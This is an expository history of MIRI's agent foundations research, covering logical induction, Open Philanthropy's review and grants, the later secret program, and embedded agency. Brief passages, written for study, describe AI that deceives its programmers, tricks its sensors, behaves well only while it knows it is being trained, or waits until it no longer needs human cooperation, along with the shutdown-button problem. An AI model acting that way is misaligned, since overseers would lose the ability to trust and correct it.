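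The market's prices for statements about its own current prices also become accurate. If the price of the nth sentence on day n is between 60 and 70 cents, and not too close to either end, then the price of the statement that the sentence's price lies in this range approaches $1. As with χ, the guarantee does not cover prices exactly at the boundary.

The results about future prices bear most directly on the Löbian obstacle. Today's price of a sentence approaches today's estimate of its price on a given later day. If the inductor expected the price to rise to 90 cents, the price would already be about 90 cents. By a stronger theorem, the inductor's probability for φ, given that φ's later price will be above 95 cents, is roughly at least 95%. Löb's theorem prevents PA from trusting its own proofs in this way.

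An inductor should not trust its later prices without limit. An example is a sentence equivalent to "this sentence's price next year will be below 50 cents". If today's inductor supposes that next year's price will be 50 cents or more, it should give the sentence a probability near zero despite the high later price, because the sentence would then be false. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided this problem by stating the theorem with a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. The inductor then trusts its later prices in general but can still correct them in such cases.

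This improves on the earlier methods because a computable reasoner can trust its later conclusions without a countdown of weaker theories or an unspecified number κ. But the trust is approximate, develops only over time, and concerns later prices in the same market. An agent that builds a successor also has to judge what the successor will do, and the theorem alone does not provide a way to do this. Researchers took up tiling with logical inductors later.

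### What the algorithm costs

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend anyone to use the algorithm. They described its running time as "abysmal" but did not calculate it, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions. The search for prices alone would be hopeless in practice, because with 30 sentences in the firm's strategy, each candidate list of prices could require checking more than a billion combinations of truth values. A useful trader may also be far down the list, and the firm initially gives trader number 1,000 a weight below 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰.

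Early prices may not make sense as probabilities. In ordinary probability theory, the probability of φ given ψ is the probability of both divided by the probability of ψ. In one of the paper's examples, the market on day 17 prices "φ and ψ" at 12 cents but ψ alone at 1 cent, which would make the probability of φ given ψ 1,200%. The paper's definition of conditional probability therefore caps it at 100%.

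Garrabrant and colleagues defended their approach by comparing it with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Like AIXI, Solomonoff's ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis and favors simpler ones. No computer can run it, but many practical methods in statistics and machine learning share its basic idea of combining many predictors and giving more weight to the accurate ones. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested trying something similar with a small set of very fast traders in a limited subject, using standard approximation methods to find the prices. They said it still had to be tested whether this would work.

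A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper* extended this defense to neural networks. Finding the best network for a set of data is computationally intractable in general, yet gradient descent, the usual training method, works well for reasons nobody fully understands. The commenter expected logical induction to also have efficient counterparts for some large class of natural problems, but acknowledged that nobody knew what they were. The comparison makes it reasonable to look for such counterparts but is weak evidence that they exist.

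Later discussion raised a stranger difficulty. The final probabilities that the prices approach do not themselves satisfy the criterion. If a market could post them unchanged from the first day, some trader would exploit it. One reader found this troubling because it seems a reasoner should be able to start from the best possible conclusions. Another found it puzzling but not serious, partly because a slightly weaker criterion would allow constant prices.

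### No guidance on what to think about or do

A logical inductor cannot direct its computation toward a particular question. A mathematician studying Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, would look for related statements and work on those. The algorithm only continues through its list of traders and processes theorems as they arrive. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested that a separate program could allocate its own computing time, using a logical inductor to predict which facts are likely to be related, but they called this idea purely speculative.

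Choosing an action raises another problem, because an agent has to consider what would happen if it did something that it will not do. If the agent is a fixed program, the assumption that it does so is logically false. Mathematicians often reason sensibly from false assumptions of this kind. In 1993, for example, they could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, there would be elliptic curves without a property called modularity. Since the theorem was proved in 1994, any conclusion follows by logic alone from the assumption that it is false, including that 1 = 2.

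Until a theorem is proved, a logical inductor has to allow for worlds in which the theorem is false. Its estimates of what would follow in those worlds may well be reasonable, but "Logical Induction" proves nothing about them. The probability that an inductor assigns to a refutable sentence approaches zero, so a probability conditional on that sentence is a ratio of two numbers that both approach zero. Christiano's probabilities had a similar defect, which could lead an agent to take the worse of two bets. For logical inductors, this limitation is more serious than the running time, because MIRI wanted a theory of agents and not only of belief, and a faster algorithm that met the same criterion would have the same gap.

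### Hunches and analogies

Yuan was enthusiastic about the paper and hoped mathematicians would pay it more attention. He thought it might explain the informal use of probability in mathematics, such as the argument that there are probably no Fermat primes beyond the known ones.

In the comments, the philosopher David Corfield doubted that the paper captured the most interesting part of mathematical belief. He described someone who is 50% sure of a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off. If the height is zero, the surface becomes a flat ring, whose area the person already knows, and a friend points out that the formula gives the right answer for it. If there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong but still gave the right answer for the ring, this purely logical information should raise the person's confidence to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. Corfield thought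 that a mathematician's larger decisions depend on noticing analogies, and he expected little help with this from an algorithm that could not direct its attention.

Benson-Tilsen replied that a logical inductor does detect analogies of a certain kind. Suppose an efficient program can write down two sequences of statements about different subjects, and corresponding statements are usually both true or both false. The market's prices for one sequence will then come to reflect its prices for the other, except where the market has more accurate prices. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies could be matched up statement by statement. Benson-Tilsen agreed and added that if human mathematicians follow some procedure for making creative leaps, a polynomial-time trader could presumably use it, and the market's prices would have to become at least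 as accurate as the mathematicians' judgments.

The criterion is strong enough that the algorithm would eventually match any efficient method of finding analogies. Corfield was dissatisfied because the algorithm does this only by trying every efficient method, which does not show what a good one looks like. Yuan suggested that how people use analogies was mainly a question for cognitive science, while the paper was about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason.

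### Uses beyond the original paper

The construction also works for sentences about subjects other than arithmetic. They could describe the pixels of webcam images, as Garrabrant and colleagues pointed out, and the deductive process could release the images as they arrived. The market would then learn to predict the images, and if some sentences were about arithmetic and others about images, it could learn about both together. Replacing the polynomial-time traders with linear-time ones gives a faster but less capable inductor.

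MIRI was interested in reasoning about highly advanced AI systems before anyone had built them. In *Logical induction*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, Critch (2016) discussed what the result implied about what a very powerful system could learn. MIRI received a grant in 2017. Later work on logical uncertainty often starts from the 2016 framework, which *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls the "crown jewel" of the subject.

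Levine connects logical induction to programs that read each other's code. FairBot defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, even if cooperation seems likely. A program that used a logical inductor could instead assign a probability to "my opponent cooperates" and revise it as the deductive process produced more theorems. It would still need a rule for turning that probability into a decision.

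## 2014 to 2017: outside reviewers judge the research agenda

In September 2016, shortly before Garrabrant and colleagues published "Logical Induction", MIRI received $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, a joint project of GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures. Karnofsky, who had criticized MIRI in 2012, was Open Philanthropy's executive director. The grant was MIRI's largest so far, but Open Philanthropy announced it with a long account of its "strong reservations" about the research. Most of the twelve reviewers who had read recent papers from the program were not impressed.

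### The agenda under review

The papers belonged to a research agenda that MIRI had set out two years earlier. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, asked how people could build a machine that is smarter than they are and reliably pursues beneficial goals. They called such a machine "aligned". Its designers would have to give it the right goals, make sure that people could still correct their mistakes, and find a design that reliably pursues whatever goals it has. Most of the agenda was about this last task, which they called highly reliable agent design. It had four topics:

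- Realistic world-models: AIXI treats an agent as separate from its environment, but a real agent is part of the world it learns about. Soares and Fallenstein asked which possible worlds such an agent should consider, and how it could find its goal in its own model of the world. Suppose the goal is to make diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms. If the agent later models the world with quantum physics, it may be unclear which parts of the model are atoms.
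- Decision theory: How can an agent work out what would happen if it took an action that it will not take? It can assume that an exact copy of itself would do the same, but nobody knew how to extend this to an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or that makes the same choice only 98% of the time.
- Logical uncertainty: How should an agent assign probabilities to statements that it has not had time to work out?
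- Vingean reflection: How can an agent trust a successor whose thoughts it cannot predict? The Löbian obstacle came under this heading.

The other two tasks had shorter lists of problems. One problem was to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button but has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Another was to notice what a set of examples leaves out. For example, an AI that learned human values from scenes of happy people might conclude that people value human-shaped objects with happy faces, and build many of them.

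Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that they could work on right away and that few other people were studying. They left out program verification, though they considered it crucial, because it already had an active research community. They also looked for problems that would be dangerous to leave to AI systems. An AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers, for example, can't be trusted to work out how to remove that incentive.

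Soares and Fallenstein, like Yudkowsky, defended the approach with the example of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. Shannon's 1950 description of ideal play showed how a machine could, and Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for general intelligence. Without one, they thought, designers could judge only by intuition whether a practical shortcut was safe.

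They accepted that developers might reach superintelligence with methods nobody understood well, but thought it unlikely that anyone could then align the resulting system. They expected the research to help whether such systems were ten years away or a hundred.

### How the review worked

Nick Beckstead led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, with Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI as technical advisors. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, its program officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and why it might matter.

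MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months. One was Fallenstein and Kumar's implementation of reflection in the theorem prover HOL4. The other four were about logical uncertainty: an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy called "Optimal Predictors", two papers by Garrabrant and others ("Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays"), and logical induction itself. MIRI had not yet written up logical induction and wanted to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it, after hearing it presented in person.

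Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to find out what an additional researcher might contribute, and wanted to avoid papers that Christiano had helped write. The sample therefore covered two of the agenda's topics and left out reflective oracles, cooperation between programs, and everything on decision theory and correction by humans. Soares had also suggested the grain of truth paper, which he thought would impress outside reviewers more than any of the four papers they received.

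*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares 2016) includes Beckstead's instructions. The outside reviewers were to judge the papers' reasoning, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and what the results added to the understanding of reasoning with limited deduction, but did not have to consider AI risk. The advisors had to judge how far each paper advanced MIRI's agenda and whether more such results would make AI safer.

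Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. The table compares Soares's predictions for the outside reviewers with the reception each paper got.

| Paper | Predicted: bad / middling / good | Reception |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection in HOL | 25% / 65% / 10% | Impressive work that few people could do |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Clearly written, but not very interesting |
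| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% / 57% / 8% | Little that was new, and gaps in the proofs |

Soares was roughly right about the two papers by Garrabrant and others, but he had given the most successful paper only a 10% chance of a good review. He had also expected no serious technical flaws.

### What the reviewers wrote

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains most of the reviews. The outside reviewer of the HOL paper estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. As far as this reviewer knew, no earlier system could handle arbitrarily long chains of programs, each checking proofs about the next. But nobody had yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. The system also seemed to lack a working proof checker inside HOL, which such a program would need.

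Both advisors who reviewed this paper doubted that practical AI systems would ever face the Löbian obstacle. One thought that systems reasoning with probabilities could learn to trust themselves from the same kinds of evidence that people use. The other expected AI systems to rely mostly on rules of thumb and to use logic only where it helped. If they did depend on proofs, this advisor saw easier solutions. Designers could add enough soundness axioms for some large but finite number of successors, or let an agent improve one component at a time.

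An outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" objected that the running time of its algorithm grows doubly exponentially. Anyone who had to stop the algorithm early and act also could not tell how far the current probability was from the final one.

An advisor argued that inductive coherence had more to do with a system's power than with its safety. A system can miss a pattern and still be safe if it is suitably unsure of its answers. But the definition of inductive coherence allows a system to be certain of something it has not proved, as long as it would correct itself with more time. The advisor preferred research on flaws in existing systems, such as the tendency of Q-learning, a popular method for learning from rewards, to overestimate how good a situation is. Researchers had recently fixed this with a variant called double Q-learning.

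"Asymptotic Convergence" describes a forecaster that combines the advice of many predictors on the results of long computations. These results may arrive after delays of any length. One outside reviewer thought that a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Another estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write out a correct argument, and found several errors in the proofs. The second reviewer also thought that assuming unlimited computing power was close to self-defeating, because the original problem was a lack of it. The same objection applies equally to the algorithm for logical induction.

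Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made "relatively limited progress" on the agenda. It judged the reviewed work, taken together, to be about what one might expect from an intelligent graduate student working without a supervisor for one to three years. The advisors generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems was crucial for reducing the risks of AI, though some thought it could help. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

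### Concessions and corrections from MIRI

MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticism reasonable. Soares agreed that neither paper by Garrabrant and others was compelling by itself, but he was interested in how they fit together. One showed how to respect logical relationships between sentences, the other showed how to learn statistical patterns, and the simplest methods for doing each were incompatible. The attempt to combine them had led to logical induction. This is a good reply to the charge that the papers led nowhere, but only two of the reviewers had seen the logical induction result. MIRI presented the finished paper in its fundraiser that autumn.

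Soares admitted that the proofs in "Asymptotic Convergence" were "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications. But he rejected a reviewer's suggestion that a standard method, which weights each predictor by its record, would have been enough. That method can fail when results come in larger and larger batches, a coin toss decides whether each batch is all ones or all zeros, and the forecaster sees none of a batch until it is over. After a big enough batch of ones, the predictor that always predicts ones has by far the best record. The method then becomes almost certain that the next batch will be ones, when the right probability is 50%.

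He also pointed out that MIRI used logic only because it had no better tool, and did not expect AI systems to work by proving theorems. Practical systems would use rules of thumb, but he expected these to fail too if they approximated an ideal that did not work. MIRI had found that letting an agent improve one component at a time did not remove the Löbian obstacle. Allowing a large but finite number of successors would avoid the problem without explaining it.

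Before the reviews, Yudkowsky had commented that difficult proofs were mostly a sign of confusion. He expected the techniques that eventually made AI safe to have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, which many readers would think they could have invented themselves. He thought most of the benefit came from stating a problem so clearly that people could see it was unsolved. If he was right, it was not a serious criticism that the reviewers found the papers' difficulty low. But his view did not answer their doubts about whether the problems mattered.

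Soares traced most of the disagreement with the advisors to two beliefs. Compared with them, he thought it would be much harder to align a very capable AI without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and easier for basic research to change which kind of AI came first.

### Why MIRI received a grant anyway

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let it hire four to six more researchers. The reviews persuaded Open Philanthropy not to, though it thought it could easily be wrong. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. Christiano had thought about the subject longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work.

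Open Philanthropy gave some of the money for other reasons. It credited MIRI with describing in depth, as early as 2001, the problem of giving AI the right values, and with drawing capable people into the field. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. Its reservations included MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" communication, which it believed had put mainstream researchers off the subject, and MIRI's lack of practical experience with machine learning. MIRI had announced a second agenda on machine learning that May, but there was too little work on it to review.

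### Dewey's case against the agenda

Open Philanthropy had promised to explain its doubts more fully, and Dewey did so in 2017 in an essay that gave his own views. It became the fullest statement of the criticism that the work had little to do with real AI. Dewey agreed with MIRI that AIXI and the standard decision theories were unsatisfactory, that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that nobody should feel safe without an explanation of what such a system was doing. But he doubted that highly reliable agent design would provide one.

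His first reason was that he knew of no case where researchers had used a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real one. AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction came closest to what MIRI wanted, but neither seemed to have helped with this. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed for its own research. For example, one might be able to describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor without learning anything about how the network works or might fail.

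Dewey's second reason was that few AI researchers strongly supported the work. He considered whether this was only because MIRI stood outside academia and wrote in an unusual style. Against that explanation, the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately and had praised the one on HOL, and researchers had taken up other topics from MIRI, such as how to keep an AI open to correction. But he admitted that philosophers had largely ignored MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a significant advance.

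Finally, he thought it was more promising to train an AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such an AI could reach a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people endorsed. The approach drew heavily on Christiano, who argued that the AI would not need to understand people perfectly. Even from a crude model of human wishes, an AI could infer that its user does not want to be killed. An AI that was roughly right would also ask for guidance and avoid manipulating people, so people could correct its mistakes over time.

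Dewey estimated that if the research became mature and people did relatively little other work on alignment, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned systems by the time advanced AI became possible. Once he took the alternatives into account, his estimate fell to about 10%. Both figures assume that the research reaches maturity. He did not estimate how likely that was, but any doubt about it would lower both figures.

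He still thought the work deserved some funding, because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it and it had a 10% chance of helping significantly. He thought MIRI was already about the right size to find out whether he was wrong.

### Replies from MIRI and others

Soares replied in the comments that MIRI did not believe an AI had to be proved safe or free of bugs. It was worried about early design choices that look small but are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and programs still have security holes because of it. Soares thought that a careful team without enough basic understanding would most likely either fail to build general AI or see that its system was misaligned and not know how to fix it.

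He was not surprised that AIXI had had little influence, since it mostly combined ideas that researchers were already using. He preferred to compare MIRI's work with that of Bayes, Turing, Shannon and Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causation. Bayesian arguments help people understand machine learning methods that are not strictly Bayesian, and he hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would be similarly useful. Dewey had himself mentioned basic science's excellent record. But a list of successful theories can't show how often theories of this kind turn out to be useful. The lack of early applications is weak evidence against basic research, but it also leaves supporters with little evidence in its favor.

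Dewey had trouble seeing which failures the research was meant to prevent. In another reply, MIRI's side explained that no problem on the agenda matched a single kind of failure. MIRI had particular failures in mind, such as an AI that misleads its programmers, and expected a better general understanding to help with many of them.

One commenter questioned Dewey's assumption that a formal description has to be complete. Programmers who write software with many simultaneous processes sometimes use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource eventually gets it". The logic doesn't cover the program's speed or appearance, but it helps them avoid a type of error that is otherwise hard to find. Someone else argued in a separate post that people paid too much attention to the algorithm for logical induction, and that the valuable part was the criterion, which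 defines precisely what it means for a reasoner not to stay stuck in an error forever. On this view, researchers could ask whether a neural network meets the criterion without building anything like MIRI's market.

Wei Dai, whose decision theory had influenced MIRI, suspected that the reviewers' preferences reflected their field. All four advisors came from machine learning or favored an approach based on it. Another commenter replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had started with MIRI's approach and moved toward machine learning. Christiano's history makes it hard to attribute the skepticism to ignorance of the work, though Dai could name several others who knew it well and whom Open Philanthropy might have asked.

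Dai also worried that Christiano's own proposals looked better only because fewer people had criticized them. Christiano thought they were easier to criticize because he had begun to write them as code. He added that MIRI would eventually face many of the same difficulties. For example, a logical inductor can be unreliable in much the same way a trained neural network can. He saw this as a reason to work on the shared difficulties before decision theory, self-reference or logical uncertainty, although he had helped produce several of MIRI's main results on those subjects.

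The two sides did not always agree on what they were debating. *Plausible cases for HRAD work*, a later post on the debate (HRAD stands for highly reliable agent designs), therefore sets out several arguments for the research, each with its own objections. One argument is that clearer concepts would be enough to help developers notice and fix problems, and another is that researchers need a precise theory from which to build an agent they understand. Dewey's evidence mainly weakens the second. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still called the approach one of the most controversial in AI safety.

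### Which arguments depend on how people build AI

The advisors' most confident statement assumed that deep learning would lead to transformative AI by 2036. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, so the deep learning part of that assumption has held up well. A large part of the chance Dewey gave the research came from the possibility that advanced AI would not resemble the systems of 2017, so by his reasoning the research's chance should now be lower. As he expected, training on human judgments has become standard, though developers still can't be sure that it produces an aligned system.

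A second forecast concerned how quickly AI would improve. One commenter thought the research would be more valuable if AI improved very suddenly, because developers would then have only one chance to get the design right. With gradual progress, they could test many systems and learn from the failures. Dewey was not convinced, because he thought trying to solve everything formally in advance might be riskier than building a system people could correct. Another participant pointed out that even with slow progress, a misaligned AI might behave well until it was powerful enough not to need human cooperation.

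Other criticisms hold for any kind of AI. A guarantee about what a reasoner will eventually believe does not show whether it is safe to act on its current beliefs, even if it reasons entirely in formal logic. The errors in the proofs also had nothing to do with forecasts.

MIRI's central claim, that nobody can align a superintelligence without understanding how it reasons, could be true even if deep learning succeeds. If it is true, the success of neural networks makes the situation more dangerous. But the claim doesn't show that MIRI's research would provide this understanding. The research could do so only if the theory applied to neural networks or if, as Soares hoped, basic research led developers toward systems that are easier to understand. Basic research has not had that effect on developers so far.

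### The larger grants

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, much sooner than it had planned to reconsider. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. The review is also evidence against the idea that a background in machine learning was enough to make a reader dismiss that work.

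Open Philanthropy's advisors had not changed their minds as a group, and on balance their opinions still left it skeptical of MIRI's research. But it now had more confidence that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI safety grants since 2016, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach over others. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes the award as by far the largest contribution MIRI had received. The grant of $1.25 million a year was meant to bring Open Philanthropy's share of MIRI's budget to about half.

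In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a further $2.65 million over two years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). This time a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, and Open Philanthropy saw the arguments for and against MIRI much as before. In 2020 it gave another $7.7 million, bringing its general support since 2016 to about $14.6 million.

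## 2017 to 2024: embedded agency, and the end of the team at MIRI

In May 2016, while Open Philanthropy's review was under way, MIRI (2016) announced a second agenda, on machine learning. Unlike the first, it started from the possibility that techniques like those then in use would produce general AI. Taylor, Critch and LaVictoire, half the research team, planned to spend most of their time on it for at least a year.

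*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed eight problems and grouped them under two obstacles. Designers have to specify the right objective and prevent harm when the objective is slightly wrong. In one problem, a classifier learns to recognize tanks from photographs in which every tank is under a cloudy sky and every scene without a tank is sunny. When it is shown a tank in sunshine, it should detect that its examples don't settle the answer and refer the question to a person. In another, a machine that has been trained on 100 burritos should make more of them without making them tiny to save money. A third is how to build a system that puts a strawberry in a room instead of tricking its sensors into detecting one.

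The machine-learning agenda did not last long. MIRI graded its progress every year from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the two subjects that covered most of the new agenda received a 1 and a 2 for 2016, although MIRI had predicted a 3 for each. Logical uncertainty and related work received a 5. By the time of MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), Taylor and LaVictoire had left, and the four new full-time researchers (Herreshoff, Demski, Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat) included several who had worked on the older problems. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) calls the machine-learning agenda "less obviously tractable" than the others. A survey for donors, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), found that MIRI's published work had changed less than the 2016 announcement suggested. Its author had thought the turn to machine learning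 was a mistake and was relieved.

### Research behind closed doors

In 2017 MIRI's senior staff concluded that general AI might arrive sooner than they had thought, partly because AlphaGo had beaten the best human Go players without any major new idea. They began an exploratory program that relied on programming and experiments, and kept it private in case the results helped other people build powerful AI faster.

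MIRI could afford this because it raised $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. About 42% of the 2017 money came from donors who had made money from cryptocurrency.

In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) described the new work only in outline. The work grew out of ideas that he, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had developed separately. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, with a new foundation for optimization that people could understand from the start. The researchers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians.

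Soares said that the purpose was the same as before, and he named it "deconfusion", meaning becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of a child who learns that 8 plus infinity is infinity, and who may then subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 is zero. The best mathematicians of 1700 were not much less confused about infinity, but a student today can avoid the mistake because later mathematicians worked out the concepts. Soares valued logical induction for the same reason. He conceded that machine learning researchers had no use for it, but it gave a sensible way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, which nobody could write down a few years earlier.

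Soares gave two main arguments for secrecy. The first was that nobody can tell in advance what an insight will lead to. It might resemble interval arithmetic, which makes a computer's calculations more trustworthy by tracking upper and lower bounds but never makes them faster, or probability theory, which turned out to be central to machine learning. The second was that researchers reported thinking more freely when they knew that their ideas would not be shared outside the group. He expected that secrecy would also mean less feedback from outsiders, make recruits harder to find, and leave donors with trouble judging the work.

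While working on the new program, he also came across a solution to the original version of the tiling problem. He said a paper on it would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

The program lasted nearly four years. According to MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), by December 2019 the staff felt they were making steady progress but were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote that the effort had "largely failed" (MIRI 2020, LessWrong). Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue, and they had no replacement ready.

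So little of the work is public that outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were wrong or just needed more time. Secrecy may have been part of the problem. After leaving MIRI, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and his impression was that this slows it considerably. He also remembered a general idea that "something would happen" if the researchers came up with something good enough, but he never knew what.

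### An agent inside its world

Research on agent foundations continued in public alongside the secret program. In 2017 Garrabrant sorted the problems in agent foundations into four new groups, and in autumn 2018 he and Demski explained them in a series of illustrated posts. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) presented the same material as a paper.

They begin with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold the whole game in his head. Since he isn't in the game, he never has to think about himself. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, she is made of the same stuff, and her own choice is one more fact about it. Demski and Garrabrant felt that they understood Alexei and did not understand Emmy. They divided their confusion about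 her as follows:

- Decision theory: How can Emmy compare actions when she will take only one of them?
- Embedded world-models: How can she represent a world that is larger than she is and contains her?
- Robust delegation: How can she build, or grow into, something more intelligent that still pursues her goals?
- Subsystem alignment: How can she keep her own parts from working against her?

The earlier results now partly answered questions about Emmy. Reflective oracles address the questions about world-models. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difficulty to mapping a road that is still under construction, when the builders will read the map and then deliberately build the road somewhere else, so no definite map can be correct. A reflective oracle avoids this problem by randomizing, and it lets an agent treat other agents as ordinary parts of the world.

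But agents with a reflective oracle still know every consequence of their beliefs, and Emmy is too small to hold them all. Logical induction does not assume that an agent knows all these consequences. Demski and Garrabrant picture logic as a tree that keeps growing from its axioms and will outgrow any container, so Emmy's beliefs about it must be incomplete. They call logical induction "an early attempt" at a theory of such beliefs.

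The Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox now came under robust delegation. The obstacle had always applied even to agents that don't modify their own code, and Demski and Garrabrant made this central. Emmy has to be able to trust her future self, which to her is just another part of the world. Someone who drives to an unfamiliar city plans the route but relies on their later self to work out some of the steps on arrival. People who build an AI more capable than themselves likewise rely on it to work out what they haven't planned. According to MIRI (2017), most of the 2016 machine-learning agenda also ended up under robust delegation.

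Subsystem alignment was new. It concerns the risk that a search through enough possible programs may find one that is itself searching for ways to achieve a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one the designers intended. For example, evolution selected for reproduction, but the people it produced want many other things and use contraception. Such a program might also behave well during training only because it has worked out that it is being trained.

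Demski and Garrabrant use a mathematical argument to show why testing cannot rule this out. Suppose a program must print only 1s, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs of length L, some print 1s for a very long time and then a 0. Let B(L) be the latest position at which any of them prints its first 0. Someone who cannot read the code would have to watch B(L) outputs to be sure that a program is safe, and B(L) grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Averaging over all programs of that length hardly helps, because there are only exponentially many of them, and B(L) divided by an exponential still grows faster than any such function.

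The argument applies to arbitrary programs, but training does not pick programs arbitrarily, so the argument gives little evidence about how likely a trained network is to act against its developers. It does show that good behavior in tests, without any understanding of the program, cannot guarantee good behavior later.

### The five-and-ten problem

The difficulty with Emmy's decisions is clearest in a problem that looks too easy to mention. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own code, and it knows that it will get whatever it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of this form:

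"If I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars."

If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

The agent may not end up with $10, even though it seems obvious that it will. To see why, let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing."

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.
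2. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. It does not take the $10. A conditional whose first part is false counts as true, so the second half of P is also true.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.

The agent's proof system can carry out this reasoning from the code, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The same effect makes two FairBots cooperate, but here it costs the agent $5, and thinking for longer would not help. Everything the agent has proved is true. It does get $5, and because it never takes the $10, nothing contradicts the claim that the $10 is worthless.

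The agent's lopsided rule, which makes taking the $10 the default, could be to blame, so Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof about both actions, shortest first, and takes whichever action has the higher payoff according to that proof. In this simple world, it quickly finds the right proof and takes the $10. In a world that is harder to predict, the right proof is longer but the misleading one stays about as short, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

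If an agent that reasons with probabilities is certain it won't take the $5, it can't work out what would happen if it did, because the calculation divides zero by zero. A little uncertainty makes the calculation possible, but the answer can still be unreasonable. Suppose an agent almost always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It will expect turning right to go badly because it would be malfunctioning whenever it turned right, and if that is why it always turns left, its reasoning has failed.

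The agent could instead try each action occasionally at random and learn from the results. This works in many cases, but an action can have different effects when it is unexpected. For example, an agent might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random, one-time theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not have predicted it, but an agent that steals as a matter of policy will not get the job.

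A related puzzle concerns things the agent might have seen. Alice draws a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and he has an incentive to be honest. Alice loses p² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing. But if she shows every low card, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws one, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob always says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents. She therefore does better if she commits in advance to hiding her card, even though she would rather show a low card once she has seen it.

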